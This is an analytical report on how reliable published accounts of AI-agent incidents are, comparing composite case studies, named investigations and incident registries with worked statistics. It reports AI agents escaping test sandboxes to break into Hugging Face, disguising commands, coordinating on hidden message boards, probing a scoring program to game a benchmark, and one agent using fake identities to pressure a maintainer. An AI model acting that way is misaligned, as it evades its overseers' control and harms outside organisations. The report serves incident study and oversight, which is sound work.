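Psychologists have argued over how much of the conjunction fallacy is bad reasoning and how much comes from people reading the question differently than intended. Either way, people make the error much less often when asked about counts rather than probabilities. Publishers could therefore add a line under the story such as "300, 200 and 400 of our 1,000 incidents had these features, and 24 had all of them," which would probably do more good than a general warning that the story is a composite.

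### Losses, counts and duplicates

Loss figures are among the least reliable parts of a disguised story. A precise number of stolen records can identify a victim, so authors have good reason to change it. Verizon did not say which stories contained altered figures, so the 2.5 million customer records in the Kemuri Water Company story can't be relied on as a measure of harm.

Merging cases makes their loss figures misleading even if the author alters none of them. In the worked example, the insurer lost 40,000 documents for a few hours and the furniture retailer lost 900 customer records. Neither the total, 40,900, nor the average, 20,450, is a loss that any company suffered. If the composite keeps the insurer's 40,000 but includes the retailer's decision to switch off approval, readers might infer that approval would have saved the documents, although an engineer had approved their deletion.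 A publisher that wants to report losses can give the real range in a table separate from any story.

The number of composites does not show how often something happens, because the author decides how many to write. Willis says she could have combined her interviews in any number of ways. Parliament would have been the same if she had made three composites instead of four. Verizon's card for social engineering, the type of attack that the fake recruiter used, lists a frequency of 16 per cent. That figure would be the same if the team had printed five stories about fake recruiters or none. Counting the stories would also overrepresent severe attacks, since Verizon picked a third of the stories for their "lethality".

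A single event can also appear several times under different descriptions. In 2006, for example, *The Lancet* published a report on a baby in Toronto who had died of opioid poisoning. His mother had been taking codeine, which the body converts into morphine, and the report attributed the death to her breast milk. Two Canadian journals published further descriptions of the same case. In 2010 *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, published "Baby boy blue", a fictional account of an infant with signs of opioid exposure through breast milk. A doctor who came across all four articles without knowing that this one was fictional might have counted four cases, or two after reading closely, when there was only one.

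It emerged in early 2026 that 138 articles in a Canadian Paediatric Society journal had described fictional cases without saying so. The journal issued corrections to the articles, which belonged to a series dating from 2000, according to Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published…* (2026). In *Separating fact from fiction* (2026), the society confirms the main facts, explains that it had asked for fictionalised cases as teaching tools, admits that the columns carried no disclaimer and apologises. The cases were invented rather than composite, but the editor used them to protect confidentiality, a familiar reason for using composites. A line of text on each article would have prevented the confusion.

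The consequences are hard to measure. The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’* found that peer-reviewed publications had cited the 138 articles at least 117 times, and that those publications had themselves been cited at least 2,194 times. Authors often cite a paper for something other than the doubtful part, so the larger number is not a count of flawed studies. The blanket correction may also have mislabelled real cases. Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrician whose article is among the 138, told the Bureau that her examples were real. To label each account correctly, a publisher needs a record of where it came from.

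Agent incidents can be double-counted in the same way, for instance if a customer blogs about a deleted database, a registry lists the incident, and a consultancy then uses it in a composite.

### How much of the case for case studies survives merging

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that one can generalise from a single case, and rejects the idea that cases are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses for other methods to test. He also argues that a discipline without many thoroughly executed case studies is ineffective because it lacks a steady supply of exemplars, or models that others can learn from.

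A single case can refute a general claim. If a vendor claims that an agent can't destroy live data as long as a person approves each command, the insurer's incident refutes that claim, because an engineer approved the command that deleted the insurer's documents. The composite built on that incident can't refute it, because it replaces the engineer's approval with the furniture retailer's decision to do without approval.

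Merging can also produce a refutation that no source supports. Suppose somebody claims that no company has yet lost live files after both switching off approval and issuing an over-broad key. A reader of the composite will think the claim is false, but it may be true, because none of the three source incidents disproves it. If the author is honest, a composite can refute a claim about a single step, but it can refute a claim about a combination only if the whole combination comes from one source.

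Doctors also value case reports as early signals, because a report on one patient can warn colleagues of a danger years before anyone has enough patients for a study. Zipursky and Juurlink (2020) recount in *The Implausibility of Neonatal Opioid Toxicity from Breastfeeding* that major health agencies around the world came to caution nursing mothers against codeine largely because of the Toronto case, and they believe the agencies were misled.

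Zipursky and Juurlink's argument depends on measurements from one mother and her child. A sample of her milk contained 87 nanograms of morphine per millilitre. If the baby had drunk a litre a day, roughly twice what one would expect at his weight, he would have taken in 87 micrograms of morphine. The suggested dose for an infant of about his size is up to 3,200 micrograms a day. The original toxicology report also gave the level of codeine in his blood, which the published accounts had left out. That level was roughly 50 times the peak in babies whose mothers take codeine while breastfeeding. They conclude that breast milk is a highly implausible explanation for the death.

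Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026) reports that the two Canadian journals later retracted their articles. The Toronto hospital where the lead author had worked looked into the *Lancet* report and called the dispute a "scientific disagreement". In February 2026, after new allegations, *The Lancet* attached an expression of concern and referred the matter to the hospital again.

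The correction came late, but it was possible because the milk and the blood came from a real mother and her child, so the two measurements had to be compatible. If the samples had come from different families, a mismatch would have meant nothing. Investigators of agent incidents rely on the same consistency when they compare an agent's command log with the storage provider's records for the same night, which nobody can do with a composite.

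A composite can work as an early warning, particularly when the risk it describes is quick to check. A team can find out in an afternoon whether its agents' keys give access to live storage, and it hardly matters whether every part of the story that prompted the check was true. A regulator would need much more evidence than that story to ban a type of agent.

In a blog post on the paediatrics affair, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) worries less about whether invented cases are labelled than about authors making them fit the point. An author who reports a real case has to stick to the facts. Gelman does not object to changing names or circumstances to protect anonymity. When a reader pressed him, he accepted that a label makes an individual invented case acceptable, but he still did not want such cases to replace real ones. Composites fall somewhere in between. Each piece has to fit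 the facts, but the author chooses and arranges the pieces, and with several hundred incidents to choose from could support almost any moral.

Willis argues that readers can have more confidence in a composite if the author shows how the interviews became the story. This transparency works well against the worry that material was invented, but less well against doubts about how it was arranged, and she accepts that readers still depend on the researcher's judgement. She also recommends checking a story against other kinds of evidence. For the MP who blamed his outspokenness for his lack of promotion, she cites research which found that politicians do feel a need to modify their views to get ahead. This supports the feeling he described but does not establish why he was passed over.

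Merging accounts also does less harm to her purpose, which was to convey how politicians understand their work. A mixture of three people's worries can do that quite well, but an engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a database needs the causes of that particular deletion.

In *Enhancing the collective, protecting the personal*, Kennedy and McElhinney distinguish between researchers who use composites as part of their method and those who use them only to present their results. For agent incidents, the second use is much safer. A firm can analyse each incident separately, publish a table of the counts, and then write a composite for people who would never read the table. Its conclusions then rest on the analysis, so they can't be changed by a composite that merges the incidents badly.

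### Two records kept apart

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews two sets of disclosures that an author could easily have combined into one story about an agent escaping from a test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model might have had internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

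Siddik compares the two records but declines to combine them into one event. One reason is that the agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's models reportedly exploited an unknown flaw in the software that restricted their internet access. Anthropic's models had a live connection because of a misconfiguration, although their instructions described an offline simulation. The reported behaviour also differed. OpenAI's models looked for material to help them cheat the evaluation, while Anthropic's treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. A merged account would suggest a common technical cause that neither record establishes. It could also lead readers to the wrong remedy, since repairing the software flaw in OpenAI's case would not fix the misconfiguration in Anthropic's.

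He marks every factual claim about the incidents as preliminary because the organisations involved wrote all the accounts and their investigations were still under way. A second record makes his review less dependent on a single event, but it does not corroborate the first because it concerns different models in a different setting. He also declines to use either record to estimate the frequency or probability of escape.

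Siddik still draws a general conclusion, that a company also has to secure the environment in which it tests a capable agent. He points out that this does not depend on both cases involving the same exploit, behaviour or management failure. He also combines OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's, which is legitimate because they describe the same event from two sides, though he calls them complementary rather than independent.

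He acknowledges that his judgements are weaker because he chose the sources and assigned the labels alone, and no second person repeated the work. He could also keep the records separate more easily than a security firm that has to protect its clients, because the companies had already named themselves. A firm that must hide names could still use his layout, with one column for each disguised incident and the common lesson stated underneath.

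### A short test for readers

Anyone who meets a story about an unnamed company and its agent can ask the following:

1. **How many real events are behind it?** If the publisher doesn't say, treat the story as an invented scenario.
2. **Did any one of them contain the whole sequence?** Without a clear yes, regard the sequence as a hypothesis, however natural it seems.
3. **Do the failure and its supposed cause come from the same event?** If not, or if nobody will say, don't spend money on the remedy until you have looked for the same weakness in your own systems.
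4. **Which numbers did the author leave alone?** Disregard every other figure for records, money or time.
5. **Could you already have counted these events?** A composite should never add one to a tally.
6. **Has anyone independent seen the sources?** If nobody has, even the individual steps rest on the publisher's word.

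## Investigations of single named incidents

When an organisation publishes an account of an incident under its own name, other people can check and question it. The victim can compare the dates with its own logs, and a reporter can ask about anything that seems to be missing. The water supplier that Verizon called Kemuri could not have corrected the account of its own incident without revealing its identity.

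Between January and July 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, or tried to, during tests of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each published an account, and Google confirmed a similar case to reporters. Outsiders can check some of these accounts much better than others, mainly because a second organisation kept records of some of the events.

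### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking and had given the agents no direct internet access. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how agents exploited a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They reached the internet from 8 July and found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of the production systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers.

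Hugging Face noticed the break-in but did not know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous agent system and a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could not tell which model the attacker had used, and incorrectly suggested that it was either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server.

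This match is the strongest evidence in the case. Each company gathered its half of the evidence before it knew about the other's, so neither could have shaped its findings to fit. The account of the exchange comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face took part in the exchange and could have contradicted that account.

### Who had which records

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from its own platform logs and from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. It retrieved the outside machine's logs while fighting the intrusion.

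*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports a joint investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the chain of thought, and on a copy of an improvised message board where agents had left one another more than 70,000 messages and files. All this material came from OpenAI. Redwood Research (2026) published the same report under the same title, so the two citations refer to one account.

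| Account | Records behind it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Platform logs and agents' logs from the outside machine | The effect on its customers |
| OpenAI | Internal alerts, system records and files the agents had stored elsewhere | How the agents got out, and the warnings OpenAI missed |
| METR and Redwood | Transcripts and message board, supplied by OpenAI | How many agents took part, and what they wrote while doing so |

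Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR all agree that agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face to try to succeed at the test. Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July, whereas OpenAI and METR date the attack itself from 11 July, probably because Hugging Face also counted the agents' preparations on the outside machine.

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to contain material related to the tests. OpenAI also says that an agent altered a private repository and proposed a code change that never reached a release, which is consistent with Hugging Face's earlier statement that its published software was clean.

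The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) had written much the same on 21 July in its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. METR concludes instead that they attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. Agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the message board, but they wrote that the scoring program would also check *how* they had obtained an answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built in such a check.

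METR could judge the agents' purpose better than Hugging Face could, because it had their reasoning text, while Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from commands. Reasoning text may not reflect what causes a model's behaviour, but here it agrees with the messages the agents sent one another. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

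OpenAI's August report traces the trouble back two months:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the software package service. Others find it and start adding their own.
- **By 26 May:** Agents have used the service to reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices the notes and some of the disallowed access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flags scanning of the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test and find a message board, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop.
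- **4 July:** The agents' activity knocks out the service. The next day responders discover that agents had gained administrator control of it, and take it offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. A day later agents have a new message board and internet access.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. All these events happened at one company in this order, so their sequence is evidence, which it would not be in a composite case study.

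The warnings made the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had little to gain from publishing them, which makes them easier to believe, but METR and Redwood, which could examine only the dates OpenAI had set, did not check them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but virtually all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, so outsiders working for OpenAI did look at more than METR saw.

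### Corrections, and how independent the investigators were

OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The original wording is defensible, but a reader would have thought that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. In July OpenAI also described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. That explanation appears in a dated update above the original text, so readers can see what changed.

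METR's report changed too. Its investigators first spent two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether an agent had used the message board. To test whether the set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript that produced each one. It estimates that the set covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

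The investigators depended on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that, except where noted, it cut nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader found the restrictions surprising but gave OpenAI credit for letting the investigators return.

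METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments in tampering. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research prototype that did most of the hacking. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

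### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI, which tests how well AI models can hack, ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

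In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The 122 runs provide a denominator for this test only. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. AISI found no real-world harm, which makes this a near miss, but harm was narrowly avoided. A member of the public opened some of the agent's code and was unharmed because they had been suspicious of it and used an isolated environment.

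AISI's investigation also found that a mistake in the instructions led the agent, in some runs, to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, which weakens the case for blaming the mistake alone. A brief anonymous account could easily have mentioned the mistake and left out the runs where the agents could have solved the task properly.

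GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service and helped to remove what the agent had left behind. This supports AISI's description of what happened there, but the count of 19 still depends on AISI's own review. AISI said it also intended to have METR conduct an independent review. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. That suggestion fits poorly with AISI's account, since the institute sells no models and admitted that it was not monitoring the test closely enough.

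### Anthropic's search of its own logs

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations. It found them after reading about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which led it to check its past evaluation runs to see whether its model, Claude, had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. All three incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that runs security evaluations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's breakdown of the six runs, in which four affected the same organisation and the other two each affected a different one. The earliest incident dated from April.

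According to the news site The State of AI, Anthropic said that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. If so, a search for victims' complaints would have missed most of these incidents, and Anthropic's logs may be the only detailed record of them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had found its own break-in and published first.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, recounts that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had left out some test sessions, and the company found the incident only when it reviewed them later. It then engaged METR to investigate. Raftari concludes that an audit's credibility is limited by its coverage, so a company that reports finding no incidents should also state which logs it searched.

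### Google and the espionage report

Google confirmed its incident only after press reports, in September 2026, and all the details that Raftari could find come from statements to journalists. In May, during an evaluation run by Irregular, Google's model Gemini accessed the systems of three real organisations. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. Google said that Gemini stopped each time and that the organisations had since learned of the access. The company reportedly saw no need for a public announcement because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

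Outsiders have no technical report, logs, model version or names of victims to check any of this against. Google is the only source for the claim that Gemini stopped, which is important because it would distinguish this case from some of Anthropic's. Irregular ran the tests for both companies, and in at least one case at each, a fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. A single mistake might have caused both sets of incidents, but Raftari points out that the public record does not establish this.

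The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a different kind of case, because people were directing the agent. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it said had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do most of the hacking. Fox Business reported in the subheading of *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* that Claude had infiltrated 30 organisations. Anthropic itself claimed about thirty targets, with successful break-ins at only a small number of them.

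Critics objected that Anthropic had not published the technical evidence that security firms usually share, such as the internet addresses and malicious files an attacker used. Other defenders can search their own logs for these, and a match would corroborate Anthropic's account. The objection does not show that Anthropic made anything up, but the most striking claim, about how much of the work the AI did, depends on records that only Anthropic holds. The company also did not name any victims who could add to those records.

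### Ranking the sources

Raftari's comparison of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases sorts evidence into three levels:

- **Level A** is primary evidence from an organisation involved in the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body.
- **Level B** is reputable secondary reporting that clearly attributes its claims.
- **Level C** is unverified synthesis or inference, or wording that appears only in an AI-generated answer.

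Raftari relies on Level A wherever he can and uses Level C only to raise questions, never to establish facts. He does this to avoid what he calls source laundering, in which an AI-generated summary puts a respected publisher's name next to a claim the publisher may not support. The summary he had of the OpenAI case was right in outline, but its phrase "escaped virtual containment" conflated several separate failures.

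The ranking helps against that danger but does not measure whether anyone has checked a claim. Level A includes both OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect its own customers' data and the match between the two companies' credentials, though the match is much better evidence. Raftari also does not print a level beside each claim, so readers have to work out what evidence each one rests on. Siddik's review is easier to use here because it marks preliminary claims in the text.

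It also helps to ask whether anyone else holds records that could contradict the account. The table applies Raftari's definitions to all five cases, including the two he did not rank.

| Case | Level of the main source | Who else could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A | Hugging Face, on the break-in, and METR, on the agents' behaviour |
| AISI | A | GitHub, on activity on its platform |
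| Anthropic's evaluations | A | Irregular and the organisations affected, though two reportedly noticed nothing |
| Google | B | Irregular and three unnamed organisations |
| Espionage campaign | A | Unnamed victims |

The espionage report ranks above the Google case by level, yet outsiders can do little more to verify it.

### From a test to ordinary use

The OpenAI case alone refutes the assumption that an agent without a direct internet connection cannot reach the internet. It also shows how the failure harmed one victim, which had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Both points hold even if the case was not typical.

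The missed warnings are harder to interpret. An investigator who knows about the break-in can pick out the alerts that preceded it, but the staff on call on 27 June did not have that knowledge. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts came to nothing, so nobody can tell whether stopping the test would have been an obvious precaution or one of many mostly pointless interruptions. The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to criticise, because by then responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service.

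The test conditions limit how far the cases apply to ordinary agents. OpenAI had removed its hacking filters, had unintentionally set some agents impossible tasks, and was running many agents side by side on a shared service. The prototype that did most of the damage had been trained to be unusually persistent. AISI had given its agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there. An agent that answers a shop's emails works under none of these conditions, and Raftari warns against applying the lessons directly to ordinary chatbots.

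OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This is a prediction by the company that sells those products, though it may be true. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold with those safeguards, played a smaller part in the attack and ran without them, so the case shows what the model can do when they are missing, not how well they work. Serious failures can also happen in ordinary use, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database during routine programming work.

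A company can still use the OpenAI case to look for the same weaknesses in its own systems, such as a service that lets agents communicate when they are meant to be separate, or credentials that many agents share. It can also decide in advance who may stop an agent and on what evidence, so that the person on call at a weekend does not have to decide alone. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on a Saturday, 27 June 2026.

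## Registries of publicly reported incidents

Few agent incidents get an investigation as thorough as the one at Hugging Face. Most are described only in a blog post, a security advisory or a short news story. Registry compilers collect these reports and describe them in the same terms, so that readers can look for patterns no single case would show. Some patterns come from the way the compilers found their cases rather than from the agents, and telling the two kinds apart takes some arithmetic.

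### From 602 candidates to 487 records

The Agent Incident Registry is among the best documented of these collections. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, software vulnerability advisories, researchers' write-ups, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. They compared identifiers, dates, quotations and titles to find candidates that described the same event, and a curator checked every proposed match. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source. They searched in English, so incidents reported only in other languages are probably underrepresented.

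Each record usually stands for one event, campaign or vulnerability, whatever its size. A malware campaign with thousands of downloads and the deletion of Lemkin's database each count as one record.

Every record must include a word-for-word quotation from a source that the compilers retrieved. This keeps out invented and half-remembered incidents but, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't establish that the source is right. A compiler could have met the requirement by quoting the OECD's mistaken phrase about "permanent data loss" at Replit. On the registry's public website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), "verified" therefore means that someone found the report, whether or not anyone confirmed the event.

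The curator also assigned or settled each record's labels, such as how the event became public and whether anyone was harmed. A second person then checked all 487 records with the existing labels visible. People tend to accept a label they have already seen when a case is doubtful, so this check can catch slips but can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed. For that reason, Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic.

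In 113 records, it is debatable whether the agent acted or played some other part, such as producing text that a person then acted on. Of the 380 records labelled as actions by the agent, 33 per cent involved realised harm. Depending on how the debatable records are classified, that share could be as low as 27 per cent or as high as 42 per cent.

The full catalogue includes attacks on AI systems that took no action themselves, and 44 records about physical machines, such as robots, that do not use generative AI. Kumar and colleagues therefore base their main figure on the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm.

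### Who published matters more than what agents did

That figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent failure hurts somebody, because the records show very different patterns when grouped by how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 | 89% |
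| Responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 336 | 81 | 24% |

In a responsible disclosure, someone finds a weakness in a product and reports it so that the vendor can fix it, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. These records rarely involve harm because the finders generally stop once they have demonstrated the weakness. In the one harmful research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented.

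The overall figure of 24 per cent is an average of two very high shares and two very low ones, and none of the four groups has a share near it. The figure depends mostly on how many records of each kind the compilers found.

If researchers had published 82 responsible disclosures instead of 164, and one of the 82 had involved harm, the registry would have 80 harmful cases among 254 records, or 31 per cent. With 328 disclosures and the same proportion of harm among them as in the original 164, it would have 83 among 500, or 17 per cent. The percentage would change even though agents had behaved identically. The extra disclosures might even have made agents safer, since vendors could have repaired more flaws.

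The high shares are also poor estimates of risk. If an agent deletes a folder that nobody needed, its user is unlikely to write about it, and a journalist is even less likely to. Failures without an attacker tend to become public because they did damage. Of the 38 known cases, 34 were harmful, but this doesn't mean that nine in ten of all such failures cause harm.

### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

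Kumar and colleagues label each record with the highest level of independence the system showed during the event. An assistant responds to a person's request, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. An approval-gated system asks before it takes an important step. A semi-autonomous system carries out several steps within a task a person has delegated, as Replit's agent did. A fully autonomous system acts continuously without a person in the loop.

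Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the records about assistants, 8 per cent of those about approval-gated systems, 24 per cent of those about semi-autonomous systems and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but these figures are weaker evidence of that than they appear, because the records about more autonomous systems reached the registry by different routes.

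| Level of autonomy | Records | With realised harm | From attacks in the wild or failures | Harm if every level had the same mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 22% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 31% |

The third and fourth columns are almost the same. Most of the registry's entries on assistants came from researchers who reported flaws before anyone was hurt, whereas more than half of its entries on fully autonomous systems came from actual attacks and failures. The comparison is therefore *confounded*, meaning that a third factor, the route to publication, is tied to both of the things being compared and may explain part of their apparent relationship.

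The last column shows the share of records with harm if every level had the same mix of routes. Across all 336 records, 28 per cent came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 72 per cent came from disclosures or demonstrations. Among assistants, harm appears in 6 of the 7 records from attacks and failures, and in 1 of the other 76. Weighting these two shares by the overall mix gives 0.28 × 6/7 + 0.72 × 1/76, or about 25 per cent. The same calculation for fully autonomous systems gives 31 per cent, so the gap between the two levels shrinks from 46 percentage points to 6. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment across the full catalogue, keeping all four routes separate, and got 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent.

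The adjusted figures are not reliable estimates of risk either. The one for approval-gated systems relies on just two records from attacks or failures. Also, if autonomy does cause more harm, more harmful events will be reported and enter the registry as attacks or failures, so equalising the routes into the registry would remove part of the effect being measured. Comparing the risk properly would require knowing how many systems of each kind were in use and what they were doing, which public disclosures don't reveal.

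### Two margins of error

Kumar and colleagues give two ranges around their 24 per cent. The first is a Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion. If the observed proportion is p̂ and there are *n* records, the interval contains every possible true proportion *p* that is close enough to p̂ to be compatible with it:

> |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96. Solving for *p* gives the two ends:

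> [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 81/336 and n = 336, the interval runs from 20 to 29 per cent.

A simpler textbook formula takes the observed proportion, p̂, plus or minus 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It gives similar answers to the Wilson interval for large samples but can fail for small ones. For the approval-gated systems, where 2 of 25 records involved harm, it gives a range from −3 to 19 per cent, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval runs from 2 to 25 per cent.

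Both formulas assume that the records are independent, but the registry's records are not. One research website, Embrace The Red, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involves realised harm. The headline figure can therefore change considerably if that site publishes more or less.

The second range accounts for this by resampling whole websites instead of single records. A computer draws websites at random from the registry, with repeats allowed, and includes all of a site's records each time the site is drawn. Embrace The Red might be drawn twice, adding 150 harmless records, or not at all. The computer then calculates the share of harmful records and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The range is 15 to 38 per cent, about two and a half times as wide as the Wilson interval.

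Even that range may be too narrow, because records from different websites can still come from the same research team or describe the same campaign. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share to 40 per cent, which is outside both ranges. The ranges measure how unstable the figure is within this collection and don't cover undisclosed incidents, so "20 to 29 per cent" is not an estimate of the likely risk from a deployed agent.

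### Manifold's ledger and the 70-day delay

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The incidents date from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The root cause was fully disclosed for only 24 per cent of incidents, and the exact model and version for only 12 per cent.

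Manifold also found that companies had not fully disclosed 92 per cent of the "core details" of an agent's setup, which include the model, standing instructions and reasoning settings. Without those details, another team can't easily tell whether its own agents are set up the same way.

Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". The 70 days are counted from the agent's first action, which may be long before anyone notices, so the figure doesn't show that companies withheld what they knew for that long. Anthropic, for example, found its break-ins only when it searched old evaluation runs.

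In another respect, 70 days is probably too short. An incident from September 2026 can appear in the ledger only if somebody disclosed it within weeks. Slower disclosures from the same month will arrive later and raise the median. This bias is greatest for the most recent incidents, so companies could appear to be disclosing faster when they are not.

Developers also disclose incidents in batches. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released details of six previously unreported incidents, along with a framework for future disclosures. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in one incident from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file in its answer. In another, from April 2026, an agent that was supposed to work only with local files put some of them on the public internet to share them with other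 agents.

A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a jump that September because one company decided to publish. That decision also ended all six delays, so they are not six independent observations of how quickly the industry reports incidents. The 75 records from one website raise the same problem for measuring harm.

### The CASE corpus and its machine coders

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) collected agent failures to test their theory that companies have to control agents at four layers: the individual agent, groups of interacting agents, human supervision, and the day-to-day operation of many agents. They screened 363 candidates and kept 62 failures, of which 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from accounts by vendors and researchers, and one from an MIT repository. The corpus includes exploits demonstrated against real products as well as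 failures that caused harm.

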